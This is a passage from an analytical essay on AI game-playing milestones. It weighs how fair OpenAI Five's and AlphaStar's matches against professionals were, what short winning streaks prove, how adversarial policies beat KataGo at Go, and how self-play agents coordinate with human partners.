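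Some inputs also gave the program information that people judge by eye or remember. According to Berner and colleagues, these inputs included the exact distance from a hero to each unit, the time until an incoming projectile would land, and the earliest and latest moments at which Roshan could reappear. Hand-written code estimated others, such as whether an enemy was attacking the hero. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, Fogged, one of the players who lost in August 2018, said that human teams stop to wonder whether they are stronger than the enemy, while the program "would just instantly know".

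OpenAI replied that it was studying strategy, not vision, and Berner and colleagues do not believe the differences significantly bias the comparison with people. This is reasonable as far as vision goes. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, a paper on fairness in matches between people and programs, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) agree that most people do not picture recognising patterns of pixels when they think of expert play. If researchers insisted on this skill, they could make no progress on games until they had solved computer vision.

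The reply does not cover attention, though, because a player with perfect eyesight still has to decide where to look. DeepMind later restricted the lists of data that one version of AlphaStar received to what was on the screen, which shows that a developer can limit a program's attention without making it process images. Berner and colleagues report no such test of OpenAI Five, so their belief about bias is unsupported.

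The program also had an advantage in giving commands. It picked its target from a list of units, so it could not misclick, whereas a person must click on a small moving figure in a crowd. When it aimed at a spot on the ground, however, it could choose only from a nine-by-nine grid, which is coarser than a mouse. It did not act unusually fast. In June 2018, OpenAI put its rate at 150 to 170 actions per minute (APM), with a maximum of 450 because it could give only one command every four frames. An article on the technology site Motherboard, quoted by Canaan and colleagues, still called the interface "basically cheating", because tournaments have disqualified people for using programmable mice.

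### Reaction time

OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, compared with about 250 for typical human visual reactions. Its reactions were delayed because it received data only every fourth frame and the game kept running while the network computed a response. Together, these delays lasted five to eight frames (167 to 267 milliseconds), with an average of 6.5 frames.

These averages make the two sides look more alike than they were. The human figure comes from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues say it probably underestimates reaction times during a game of Dota. The program's reaction time also stayed the same however much was going on. If a dangerous spell takes 400 milliseconds to cast, the program can always respond with at least 130 milliseconds to spare. A person might respond in time while watching the right enemy, but will probably be too late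 when looking somewhere else.

This may explain what the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed in 2018. Canaan and colleagues report that he pointed to moments when the program interrupted a spell, or combined several heroes' powerful abilities, in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though OpenAI had set its reaction time at 200 milliseconds. Cook thought well of the benchmark overall, but he suggested that we might "re-examine the entire idea of humans playing against computers", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts*.

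Irpan describes how the program's fast reactions defeated a human team's plan in the August 2018 match. One player chose Axe, a hero who can teleport into a group of enemies and force them to attack him. Every time Axe came into range, the program instantly cast Hex, which disabled him. The plan is worth trying against a human team because humans sometimes react too slowly to stop it.

Another of the players, MoonMeander, told PC Gamer about a courier that delivered a healing item at exactly the right frame, and the program's hero used it at once. "No way a human could have done that," he said. The credit belongs partly to OpenAI's engineers, because a hand-written script controlled the courier.

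OpenAI has some evidence that reflexes were not decisive. Before that match, it slowed the program's reactions from 80 milliseconds to 200 and reported no sign that the program played differently. It attributed the program's strength to teamwork. If the program had depended heavily on speed, such a large delay should have hurt it. But OpenAI published no win rates for the comparison. Also, 200 milliseconds is still quick by human standards, and nobody knows how the program would have played with a delay of, say, 400.

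After the win over OG, Irpan (2019) wrote that the program now seemed to have very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones, and guessed that OpenAI had added a delay. The published average reaction times of the earlier and later versions differ by only 17 milliseconds, so the impression probably had another cause.

OpenAI barred illusions, the extra copies of a hero, from the August match. The players had assumed this was to spare the program from having to tell which copies were real. They later learned that OpenAI was also concerned that the program would control several units at once with a perfection no person could match. This may have been a second reason for leaving such units out, besides the technical complexity.

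### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

Hand speed matters more in StarCraft II. In its ten wins over TLO and MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose keyboard settings inflated his figure. AlphaStar's average reaction time was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or direct access to the game's data. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's effective APM in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's.

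DeepMind had capped the program at 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute, according to Irpan. Viewers still spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, which the cap allowed. A limit of 600 APM over five seconds permits 50 actions, and if the program takes all 50 in two seconds, it briefly acts at 1,500 APM.

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, checked the recordings to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average (180 APM to MaNa's 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 to 615). But MaNa reached his peak early, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, and most of its actions there were precisely timed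 commands to individual units.

Peaks in human players' APM can be misleading even when the actions are useful. Korzekwa found a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, averaged 600 APM, but many of those actions were repeats of an order to produce new units, which a player can give by holding down a key. Korzekwa also added pointless actions to a game of his own. This raised his average from 50 APM to 130, and he played about as well as before.

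He then compared peaks in combat, using the five games against MaNa and 15 games between professionals.

| Five-second averages | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Usual peaks outside combat | About 550–600 APM | Not given |
| Peaks in combat | Usually 200–350 APM; none clearly above 400–450 | Above 400 APM 14 times, above 500 six times |
| Lowest combat peak in a won game | 215 APM | Just under 500 APM |

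Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He cautioned that he judged for himself which moments counted as combat, that he is not an expert player, and that his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds. Errors from these sources could shift the numbers somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for a gap this large, since AlphaStar needed more than twice the combat speed with which a professional had won.

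A former semi-professional player objected that the whole debate misunderstands StarCraft. The player argued that MaNa's idle key-tapping proves human hands can move faster than they ever do in battle, where people are limited by the time they need to work out the next action. On this view, being good at the game simply means computing the right actions very fast, and blaming a loss to AlphaStar on its clicking is like blaming a loss to AlphaZero at speed chess on how quickly it moves the pieces.

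This is a good reply to the charge of cheating, although tapping two keys is easier than clicking on the right soldier in a moving crowd. It is less helpful for treating the win as a step toward AGI. If AlphaStar won by making many small correct decisions faster than MaNa could, it had a real skill, but not the long-term planning that DeepMind cited as a reason for choosing StarCraft. The objector accepted this and suggested that researchers interested in planning choose a game that nobody can win without it.

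The fourth game against MaNa is the clearest example of speed substituting for strategy. AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, ranged units that can teleport a short distance. Immortals normally beat Stalkers, so a human player would usually have to build different units. AlphaStar kept its Stalkers and controlled them so well that they gradually destroyed all of MaNa's Immortals. Irpan suspected the strategy works only with superhuman control, but he still found the achievement impressive because earlier StarCraft programs had used thousands of actions per minute without coming near professional level. Speed made AlphaStar's decisions more effective, but the program still had to choose when to advance and retreat.

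### The camera and the slower AlphaStar

AlphaStar also won those ten games without having to move the game's camera. It received data on every visible unit, as if the whole map fitted on one screen. As soon as MaNa's Dark Templars came into range, AlphaStar began building the units that detect them. Dark Templars are cloaked and show up only as a faint shimmer, which a person has to notice, but AlphaStar's data gave each one's type and position and listed it as cloaked.

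DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar switched its focus about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two professionals did. But AlphaStar used no actions to switch, and it kept receiving data from the rest of the map.

The version of AlphaStar that lost to MaNa live had to use a camera. DeepMind had rated it almost as strong as the version without one, and treated this as evidence that the wider view had not mattered. But that rating came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, not against professionals. AI Impacts gives three possible reasons for the loss: the program struggled to use the camera, seven days of training were too few, or MaNa had found a flaw that the earlier versions shared. Korzekwa leaned toward the first two, though one game is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The program seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and during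 training, versions with as little practice had lost 94% of their games to the ones that later beat MaNa.

DeepMind's later paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, includes a cleaner comparison. Versions of the program trained only to imitate human games played against StarCraft II's strongest standard bot. They won 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it. Having to choose where to look roughly tripled their losses, though the bot was a much weaker opponent than MaNa.

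For the version that played people online later in 2019, DeepMind kept the camera and tightened the speed limits. According to Packt Hub, the new cap was 22 non-duplicate actions every five seconds, less than half the earlier 50. In recordings that players believed to be of AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM, all outside combat. DeepMind described the conditions as professionally approved.

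Under these limits, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. This is strong evidence that AlphaStar did not need superhuman speed to play very well. But Korzekwa estimated that it would not have been the favorite in a rematch with TLO, whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0. The later version may have been weaker because it lost the speed and whole-map view, but it also had to play all three races and more than one map.

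Even with these limits, its play did not look fully human. The games were meant to be blind, but players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. When they watched the recordings, they found actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person.

DeepMind also trained small-scale versions with different speed limits. Slower ones did worse, but so did faster ones. Removing the limit lowered the program's rating from 1,540 to 1,392 Elo, a gap at which the stronger side wins about 70% of games. DeepMind suggested that training the faster versions did more to refine their control of units and less to teach them varied strategies. If so, a speed limit helps training as well as fairness, because it removes an easy way to win that keeps a program from learning other ways.

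### Seven kinds of fairness

Speed and vision are two of several ways a program and a person can be unequal. Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven dimensions of fairness and treat each as a matter of degree. Their definitions can be used to score the OG match, although they did not score it themselves.

| Dimension | What it compares | OpenAI Five against OG | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | All visible data at once, against one screen at a time | Program, large |
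| Output | Available actions, speed, precision and communication | Exact targets and steady reactions, against mouse and keyboard | Program, moderate |
| Experience | Time spent playing, and under what conditions | 45,000 years of the reduced game, against careers in the full one | Program, very large |
| Knowledge | Information that other people compiled | Item lists, scripts and a table of line-ups, against what OG had learned from guides and other players | Program, slight |
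| Compute | Processing power | Huge in training, modest during play | Unclear |
| Psychological | Effects of nerves, fear and fatigue | None, against a public match on stage | Program, size unknown |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge that helps in the game | None, against ordinary human lives | OG, slight |

The score for knowledge is debatable. OG's players could draw on the large body of writing about Dota 2, but OpenAI's engineers drew on it too. Berner and colleagues thank one person for his popular player guides and item lists, and another for a strategy for saving gold. The program's main advantage was in the draft, where it could look up its estimated chance of winning for any pair of line-ups. Canaan and colleagues mention lookup tables as a typical example of this kind of problem, since most competitions between people forbid them.

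Compute is hard to compare because there is no common unit. Canaan and colleagues consider power consumption, number of neurons, positions searched and money, which would each give a different answer. OpenAI Five searched no positions during play. Running its 159-million-parameter network 7.5 times a second for each of five heroes takes roughly 12 billion operations a second, which a single graphics chip can handle. Nearly all of the computation went into training, and nobody knows how to measure the equivalent in a human childhood.

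Because a program does not get nervous, some of the tactics that human players use against each other do not work on it. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realised how much of his play relied on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". The players who faced OpenAI Five in 2018 said it played without hesitation or fear. OG could not unsettle OpenAI Five by threatening it, but no one has measured how much this contributed to the result.

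Common sense usually gives people a large advantage, because they know without being told that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting. It helped OG less in Dota 2, because the program's input already labelled every object and its reward specified what was valuable. The program still lacked some of what people learn about walls long before they play video games. In August 2018, a human player created a barrier in front of one of its heroes, and the hero stood there without trying to escape.

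Competitions between people mainly regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs. Most other differences count as skill, and spectators admire a player who knows more or stays calmer. By that standard, the fair complaints about the OG match concern what the program could see and how precisely it could act. Elon Musk's proposed terms for the Grok 5 match address both by requiring a camera pointed at the monitor and reactions no faster than a person's.

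### Claims that need a fair match

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a lifetime of human experiences. They infer that success at a single game can never establish human-level intelligence.

Taken strictly, their standard would also rule out matches between people, because no two players have the same upbringing or composure. Yet tournaments are informative, so a result can be evidence of ability without complete fairness. A program's win is evidence of a particular ability only if the program's advantages could not easily have produced the win without that ability.

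OpenAI Five's win does not show that it had human-level intelligence. Such intelligence includes finding what matters on a crowded screen, learning from a few games rather than millions, and using knowledge from outside the game. Under the conditions of the match, the program could win without any of these abilities.

The claim that OpenAI Five could plan under hidden information is much narrower, and most of the seven dimensions have little bearing on it. The game hid enemies from both teams. The program's enormous experience may explain how it learned to plan, but does not suggest that it couldn't, and staying calm would not help it work out where an enemy had gone. Its fast, accurate reactions are the main problem for the claim, because a team that can stop an ambush after it has started has less need to predict it. The win alone is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it would have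 been with slower reactions. Raiman and colleagues also found signs in the program's memory that it was planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. That evidence does not depend on whether the match was fair, and reflexes cannot explain it because they work over much shorter times.

Korzekwa similarly wrote that AlphaStar shows either that AI can plan over long periods and balance competing priorities, or that some tasks that seem to need those abilities can be done without them, at least at a high level. Limiting a program's speed and view helps decide between these explanations because it removes some other ways to win. AlphaStar still beat most Grandmaster-level opponents after DeepMind imposed such limits. OpenAI never ran the equivalent experiment with a camera, so it is unknown how much of its program's margin over OG came from the interface.

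## Unusual play, short matches and the limits of a winning record

OG and OpenAI Five played only two games. Even with identical equipment, that would be weak evidence of how often the program would win, and even weaker evidence of how it would do against people who play differently from OG.

### What two wins rule out

Call the program's true chance of beating OG in a single game p. If the games are independent, its chance of winning both is p × p. By the usual 95% standard, a value of p is ruled out if it would have produced a 2–0 win less than 5% of the time. The cut-off is where

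p² = 0.05, so p = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

The 2–0 win over OG rules out only a true win rate below about 22%. A program exactly as good as OG would win 2–0 25% of the time, and one that lost 70% of its games would do so 9% of the time.

Assuming the two games were independent is generous, because the same five people played both on the same day, and any nerves or poor preparation would have hurt them in both. In the extreme case, where the second game was certain to have the same result as the first, the two wins count as one and the cut-off falls to 5%.

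OG, the world champions, may not have been the strongest available opponent either. Irpan noted that a ranking based on tournament results placed the team eleventh at the time. He didn't think this mattered, because programs that reached semi-professional level had usually needed only more training to improve further.

Longer streaks rule out more. For n straight wins, the cut-off is 0.05 to the power 1/n.

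| Record | Straight wins | True win rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2 | Below 22% |
| One-on-one bot against Sumail, 2017 | 6 | Below 61% |
| One-on-one bot against Arteezy, 2017 | 10 | Below 74% |
| OpenAI Five against four professional teams, October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | Below 78% |

The last row is much better evidence of professional strength than the OG match alone, but it slightly overstates how good the program was because the count begins just after its last defeats. The program was also still training, and the rules varied.

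Even a long winning streak is evidence only about opponents like those in it. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), one version of its bot beat the leading professional Arteezy 10–0 but then lost two games out of three to Sumail, another leading professional. Sumail lost 6–0 to the next day's version and called it unbeatable.

Visitors to The International then played the one-on-one bot more than 1,000 times, trying to win by any means, and found three methods that worked. The first was to lure the bot's creeps, as they appeared, into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell. The second was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot and use the speed to get an early kill. The third, the only one OpenAI described as taking a lot of skill, was to land several difficult spells at the very start. Irpan recalled that the visitors had faced an older version,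 so they may not have beaten the same bot that Sumail had praised.

### Four days against the public

OpenAI wanted to see whether people would find similar tricks against the five-player program. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it ran OpenAI Five Arena, in which anyone could play the version that had beaten OG. Berner and colleagues report that the program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

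OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes right after an unfavorable draft. The program never quit, so OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The human side would probably have lost most of the abandoned games, so this percentage may slightly understate the program's performance.

These numbers rule out luck as an explanation for the program's strength, but a win rate also depends on who the opponents are. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first human team to win, after 459 games and a little over six hours. The 115 players who beat the program had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, when 5,000 was around the 95th percentile.

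The day after the OG match, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick the program handled badly. He thought the number of attempts would matter more than skill. Somebody did find such a trick, but the winners were mostly very good players.

### The team that won ten in a row

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Press accounts disagree about the shorter streaks. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credited three other teams with three straight wins each, which would bring the total to at least 44 rather than 42. GamesBeat put the win rate of teams with at least one win at 24%.

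The ten-win streak was almost certainly not luck. A team with an even chance in every game would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten in a row. If all 29 winning teams had been that good and each had made one attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 3%.

According to ONE Esports, the team won by avoiding group fights and attacking buildings in whichever lane the program's heroes had left, a tactic known as split-pushing. The players killed the program's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the program's heroes could not break in. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and reach buildings, and they bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the program's ancient was exposed, its heroes were slow to return to defend it, and the team destroyed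 it quickly.

At least one of these tactics, killing creep waves early, was not enough by itself. WIN.gg reported that OG had also done this in its first game and lost. The Arena team combined several tactics into a plan that kept the program away from what it did best. According to Canaan and colleagues, Mike Cook warned in 2018 that skill in one part of the game, such as group fights, could give an illusion of greater overall competence.

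Brockman wrote afterwards that the program's scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought it could still learn to handle invisibility. He also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written game bots. That seems fair, given how much chance players had to find them. They shared the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so everyone faced the same version for four days. Even so, only one team is known to have won dependably. Chollet's remark that players found "reliable ways" to beat the program is true of that team, but it makes the problem sound more widespread than the record shows.

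### What self-play leaves out

Its 45,000 years of practice did not prepare OpenAI Five for opponents who refuse to fight. In self-play, a program faces only the strategies its own copies try. OpenAI Five relied heavily on group battles, according to Berner and colleagues, and in training both teams played that way. Few of its practice games probably featured a team that spent the whole match running away and hitting buildings.

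Training also tends to discard strategies that work only when played well. If a copy sneaks toward an undefended tower, its first attempts are clumsy, the hero dies, and the penalty makes the policy less likely to try again. No copy then becomes good at the strategy, so no copy has to learn to defend against it. More generally, Berner and colleagues write that the longer the exact series of actions that leads to a reward, the less likely a program is to find it by chance.

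OpenAI partly addressed gaps in the training games by having the system play older versions of itself and by randomizing some conditions. But the older versions came from the same training run, and people had to choose what to randomize. The remaining gaps probably explain the ten losses, though nobody has traced those losses to particular gaps.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

People had four days to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses by hand. A more thorough method is to train a second program solely to beat the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses each move by searching ahead with a neural network. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

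There was some reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, but KataGo was far better than any human.

The new program, called the adversary, began with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but could not read its parameters. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full KataGo and learned little, so the researchers started it against an early version. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or one that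 searched more.

The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and the new adversary found a different weakness.

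In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The results against the original KataGo, without the added rule, were as follows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
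|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

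The adversary was nonetheless bad at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The test was imperfect, because the adversary was still predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. But a rating system that gives each player one number cannot describe these results. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo, which is above every professional, and the novice would then be rated above all of them. The TrueSkill scores that OpenAI used to track its Dota program also assume that one number can describe a player's skill.

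Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, written by a Go player, wrongly assumed that the adversary must be a strong player and that no human could copy it.

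Go players had used KataGo to practice and analyze games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. So the fact that the public found no easy trick in four days of Arena is poor evidence that OpenAI Five didn't have one. Nobody appears to have trained an adversary against OpenAI Five, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness to some degree. With no further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the ring strategy.

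### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

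Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had had more time to train on it, along with two others. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program. With KataGo searching 65,536 visits per move, adversaries did this well:

| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 56% |
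| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defender could beat every attacker it had trained against. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

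Most of the successful attacks varied the size or shape of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, and a player who understands the attack can easily tell a novice how to avoid it, but the networks had to learn the variations more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues had tried the vision transformer to find out whether KataGo's usual type of network caused the weakness. The weakness remained, so they regard self-play as a likely cause, though they do not rule out that some other network would avoid the problem.

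More encouragingly, they also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If finding attacks took less computation, a program could train against far more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible way to find them more efficiently, a method called MADRID that, without training an opponent, searches for varied situations in which a program fails. But finding more failures does not ensure that a network will learn what they have in common, which is where KataGo's defences fell short.

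### Learning between games

Human champions have exploitable habits too. In 2017, a semi-professional player who tested for OpenAI surprised Arteezy with a strategy he had learned from the one-on-one bot. Arteezy remarked that another player had used it against him once before. People would call a human team that won 99% of its games against more than 3,000 challengers superb, even if one opponent had worked out how to beat it.

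A professional team that lost twice to split-pushing would talk it over and keep a player back to defend, but OpenAI Five began its tenth game against the Arena team with exactly the same policy as its first. Ten losses to one plan therefore weaken a claim of general intelligence more than ten losses to ten different plans, even though they lower the win rate by the same amount.

Leaving the program's learning switched on would hardly have helped, because ten more games would have added little to the roughly three million it trained on each day (250 years of play at 45 minutes a match). In practice, its developers adapted it by noticing a weakness, changing the training, and waiting. Tseng and colleagues suggest building programs that update themselves while an opponent is still looking for a weakness, which would be closer to how people adapt. A comment that Packt Hub (2019) reproduced after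 the OG match compared OpenAI Five to an insect, whose instincts can cope with some unexpected events but which "can't quickly adapt to pick up new skills".

Asked after the match how OG would do in more games, its player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said the team would surely win one of five, and that after 50 it would be winning "very very reliably". Irpan took this as a sign of how much pride people take in learning from a few examples. The evidence that teams can adapt this way is mixed. SG Esports had lost four games to the program in a single day without working out how to beat it, and most Arena winners could not repeat their success. MaNa beat AlphaStar live after five straight losses, but he was playing a different version. The ten-win team did learn to beat OpenAI's program reliably, so what Sundstein described was possible, but OpenAI retired the program from competition before OG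 could play 50 games against it.

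## Whether the skill or the method carried over

OpenAI Five did not learn from its Arena games, but its developers could train it further, and they had to whenever Dota 2 changed. A new version of the game differed only slightly from what the network had been trained on. Playing with unfamiliar teammates was a larger change, and working with robots or language was a much larger one.

### New versions of the game

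Three updates to Dota 2 came out while OpenAI Five was training. According to Berner and colleagues, version 7.19 added items and abilities in August 2018, version 7.20 changed the map and gave heroes an extra item slot in December, and version 7.21 came out in April 2019. Each time, engineers used surgery to adapt the network to the new version, then resumed training. After the OG match, OpenAI described this as transfer learning and said that carrying a trained network across such changes was still an open problem in other areas of reinforcement learning.

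Rerun took two months to train from scratch, so restarting after each of the twenty major surgeries would have lengthened the project from ten months to 40. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive because they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports that training continued through game updates without loss of performance, so most of what the network had learned evidently still applied. This is transfer, but only between very similar versions of the same game. A professional can read in the release notes that a spell now does less damage and adjust before the next match, whereas the network had to play more games to learn the effect of such a change.

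### Five copies and a setting called team spirit

When OpenAI announced in June 2018 that its program was beating amateur teams, Bill Gates tweeted that this was a big deal because "their victory required teamwork and collaboration" (reproduced in MMOBomb's *AI Teams Can Beat Humans At Dota 2, Impressing Bill Gates*). Whether he was right about the teamwork depends on what the team consisted of.

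The five players were copies of one network with almost the same view of the match, and OpenAI gave them no way to message each other. Each copy sampled its own actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so none could predict with certainty what the others would do next.

OpenAI also controlled how much each hero gained from its teammates' success. The setting, team spirit, is a number τ between 0 and 1:

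hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6, while its four teammates earn nothing. Leaving aside other reward adjustments, the 0.6 is divided as follows.

| Team spirit | Hero who collected the gold | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Only a team spirit of 1, the highest setting, matches the real aim, since a Dota 2 team wins or loses together. But an agent learns poorly from this setting early in training, because most of its reward has nothing to do with its own actions. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that 0 worked best at the start of training and 0.5 worked best somewhat later. They expected 1 to be best in the end, and OpenAI gradually raised the setting to 1 during the main run.

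At that setting, a hero received a fifth of the one-point penalty for each death, whether its own or a teammate's. This may be why the commentator Sheever felt that a computer-controlled hero had given its life for her. Players who found the program selfless were describing something real about its behavior, which came from a number OpenAI had chosen.

OpenAI briefly varied team spirit from game to game and gave the network the current value, hoping it would explore both selfish and selfless play. OpenAI soon decided this was not helping and stopped. The copies therefore had little practice with teammates whose priorities differed from their own.

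OpenAI Five's coordination was somewhere between a human team's and that of a StarCraft player moving forty soldiers together, which people don't usually call teamwork because one person controls them all. OpenAI Five's players were copies of the same program. They had to coordinate without a central commander, but they never had to work out what a different kind of player intended.

### Playing alongside people

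Greg Brockman told MIT Technology Review that coordination can "emerge very naturally out of the incentives" (*A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans in a complex computer*, 2018). He said OpenAI had replaced one of the five copies of its program with a person and that this worked very well. The person "described himself as feeling very well supported". Ten months later, OpenAI wrote that it had been very surprised by how well its program played with people. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though perhaps one substitute in a private game had not convinced the team.

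In the exhibition at the OG event, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against two other commentators, Capitalist and ODPixel, with three computer-controlled heroes on each team. Because both teams were mixed, the result doesn't show how a mixed team would do against five people or five copies of the network.

Far more people tried the cooperative mode in Arena the following week. Engadget reported OpenAI's total of 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five for every competitive one, and WIN.gg reported 18,689 participants. OpenAI's totals for the event don't include a measure of how well the mixed teams coordinated. OpenAI did report that its testers said they felt supported, learned from their computer-controlled teammates and had fun.

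OpenAI called this zero-shot transfer, meaning that the network handled a new situation without training for it. The description is fair, since every teammate in training had been a copy of the network. But a team can win without coordinating well, because three heroes who fight very well on their own can make up for much of what two confused people do wrong. A better test would compare the win rate when people replace two of the copies with the win rate when weaker programs of about the same individual skill as those people replace them. If the teams with people won as often as the teams with programs, the network would be coping with unfamiliar habits.

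OpenAI seems to have recognized the limits, because in the same post it listed "true human-AI cooperation" among the things it still hoped to achieve with Dota 2.

### Cooking with strangers

Six months after the OG match, Carroll, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley and Princeton published an experiment that separates coordination from individual skill much more clearly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) begins by distinguishing opponents from partners.

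In their competitive example, a program expects a perfect opponent and chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In their cooperative example, the program expects a perfect partner and chooses the option that should bring them both 8. The person makes the same kind of mistake, and they get 1, the worst result available. An opponent's error is a gift, while a partner's error hurts both players, especially if the program did not see it coming. A program could therefore beat people it had never met and still be a poor teammate for them. (The ten-game streak in Arena and the attack on KataGo show that unfamiliar opponents can cause trouble too, when self-play has not prepared a program for them.)

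Partners trained together may also develop private signals. Carroll and colleagues cite programs that learned Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints. The programs used "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play, which a human partner would be unlikely to guess.

To test the idea, the researchers wrote a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it, and each soup earns both of them 20 points. There were five kitchens, some cramped and some with the onions and pots on opposite sides of a counter. In each, the researchers trained several kinds of agent, of which three matter most here:

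- a self-play agent, trained with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five
- an agent that practised with a population of other agents
- an agent also trained with PPO, but alongside a simple model of a human player, which imitated recordings of people

The human model was crude. The researchers had only about 16 usable recordings per kitchen, and the model sometimes got stuck and had to take a random step.

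The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. They did far worse with a second human model, which the researchers had built from separate recordings, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The same happened to the agents trained in a population.

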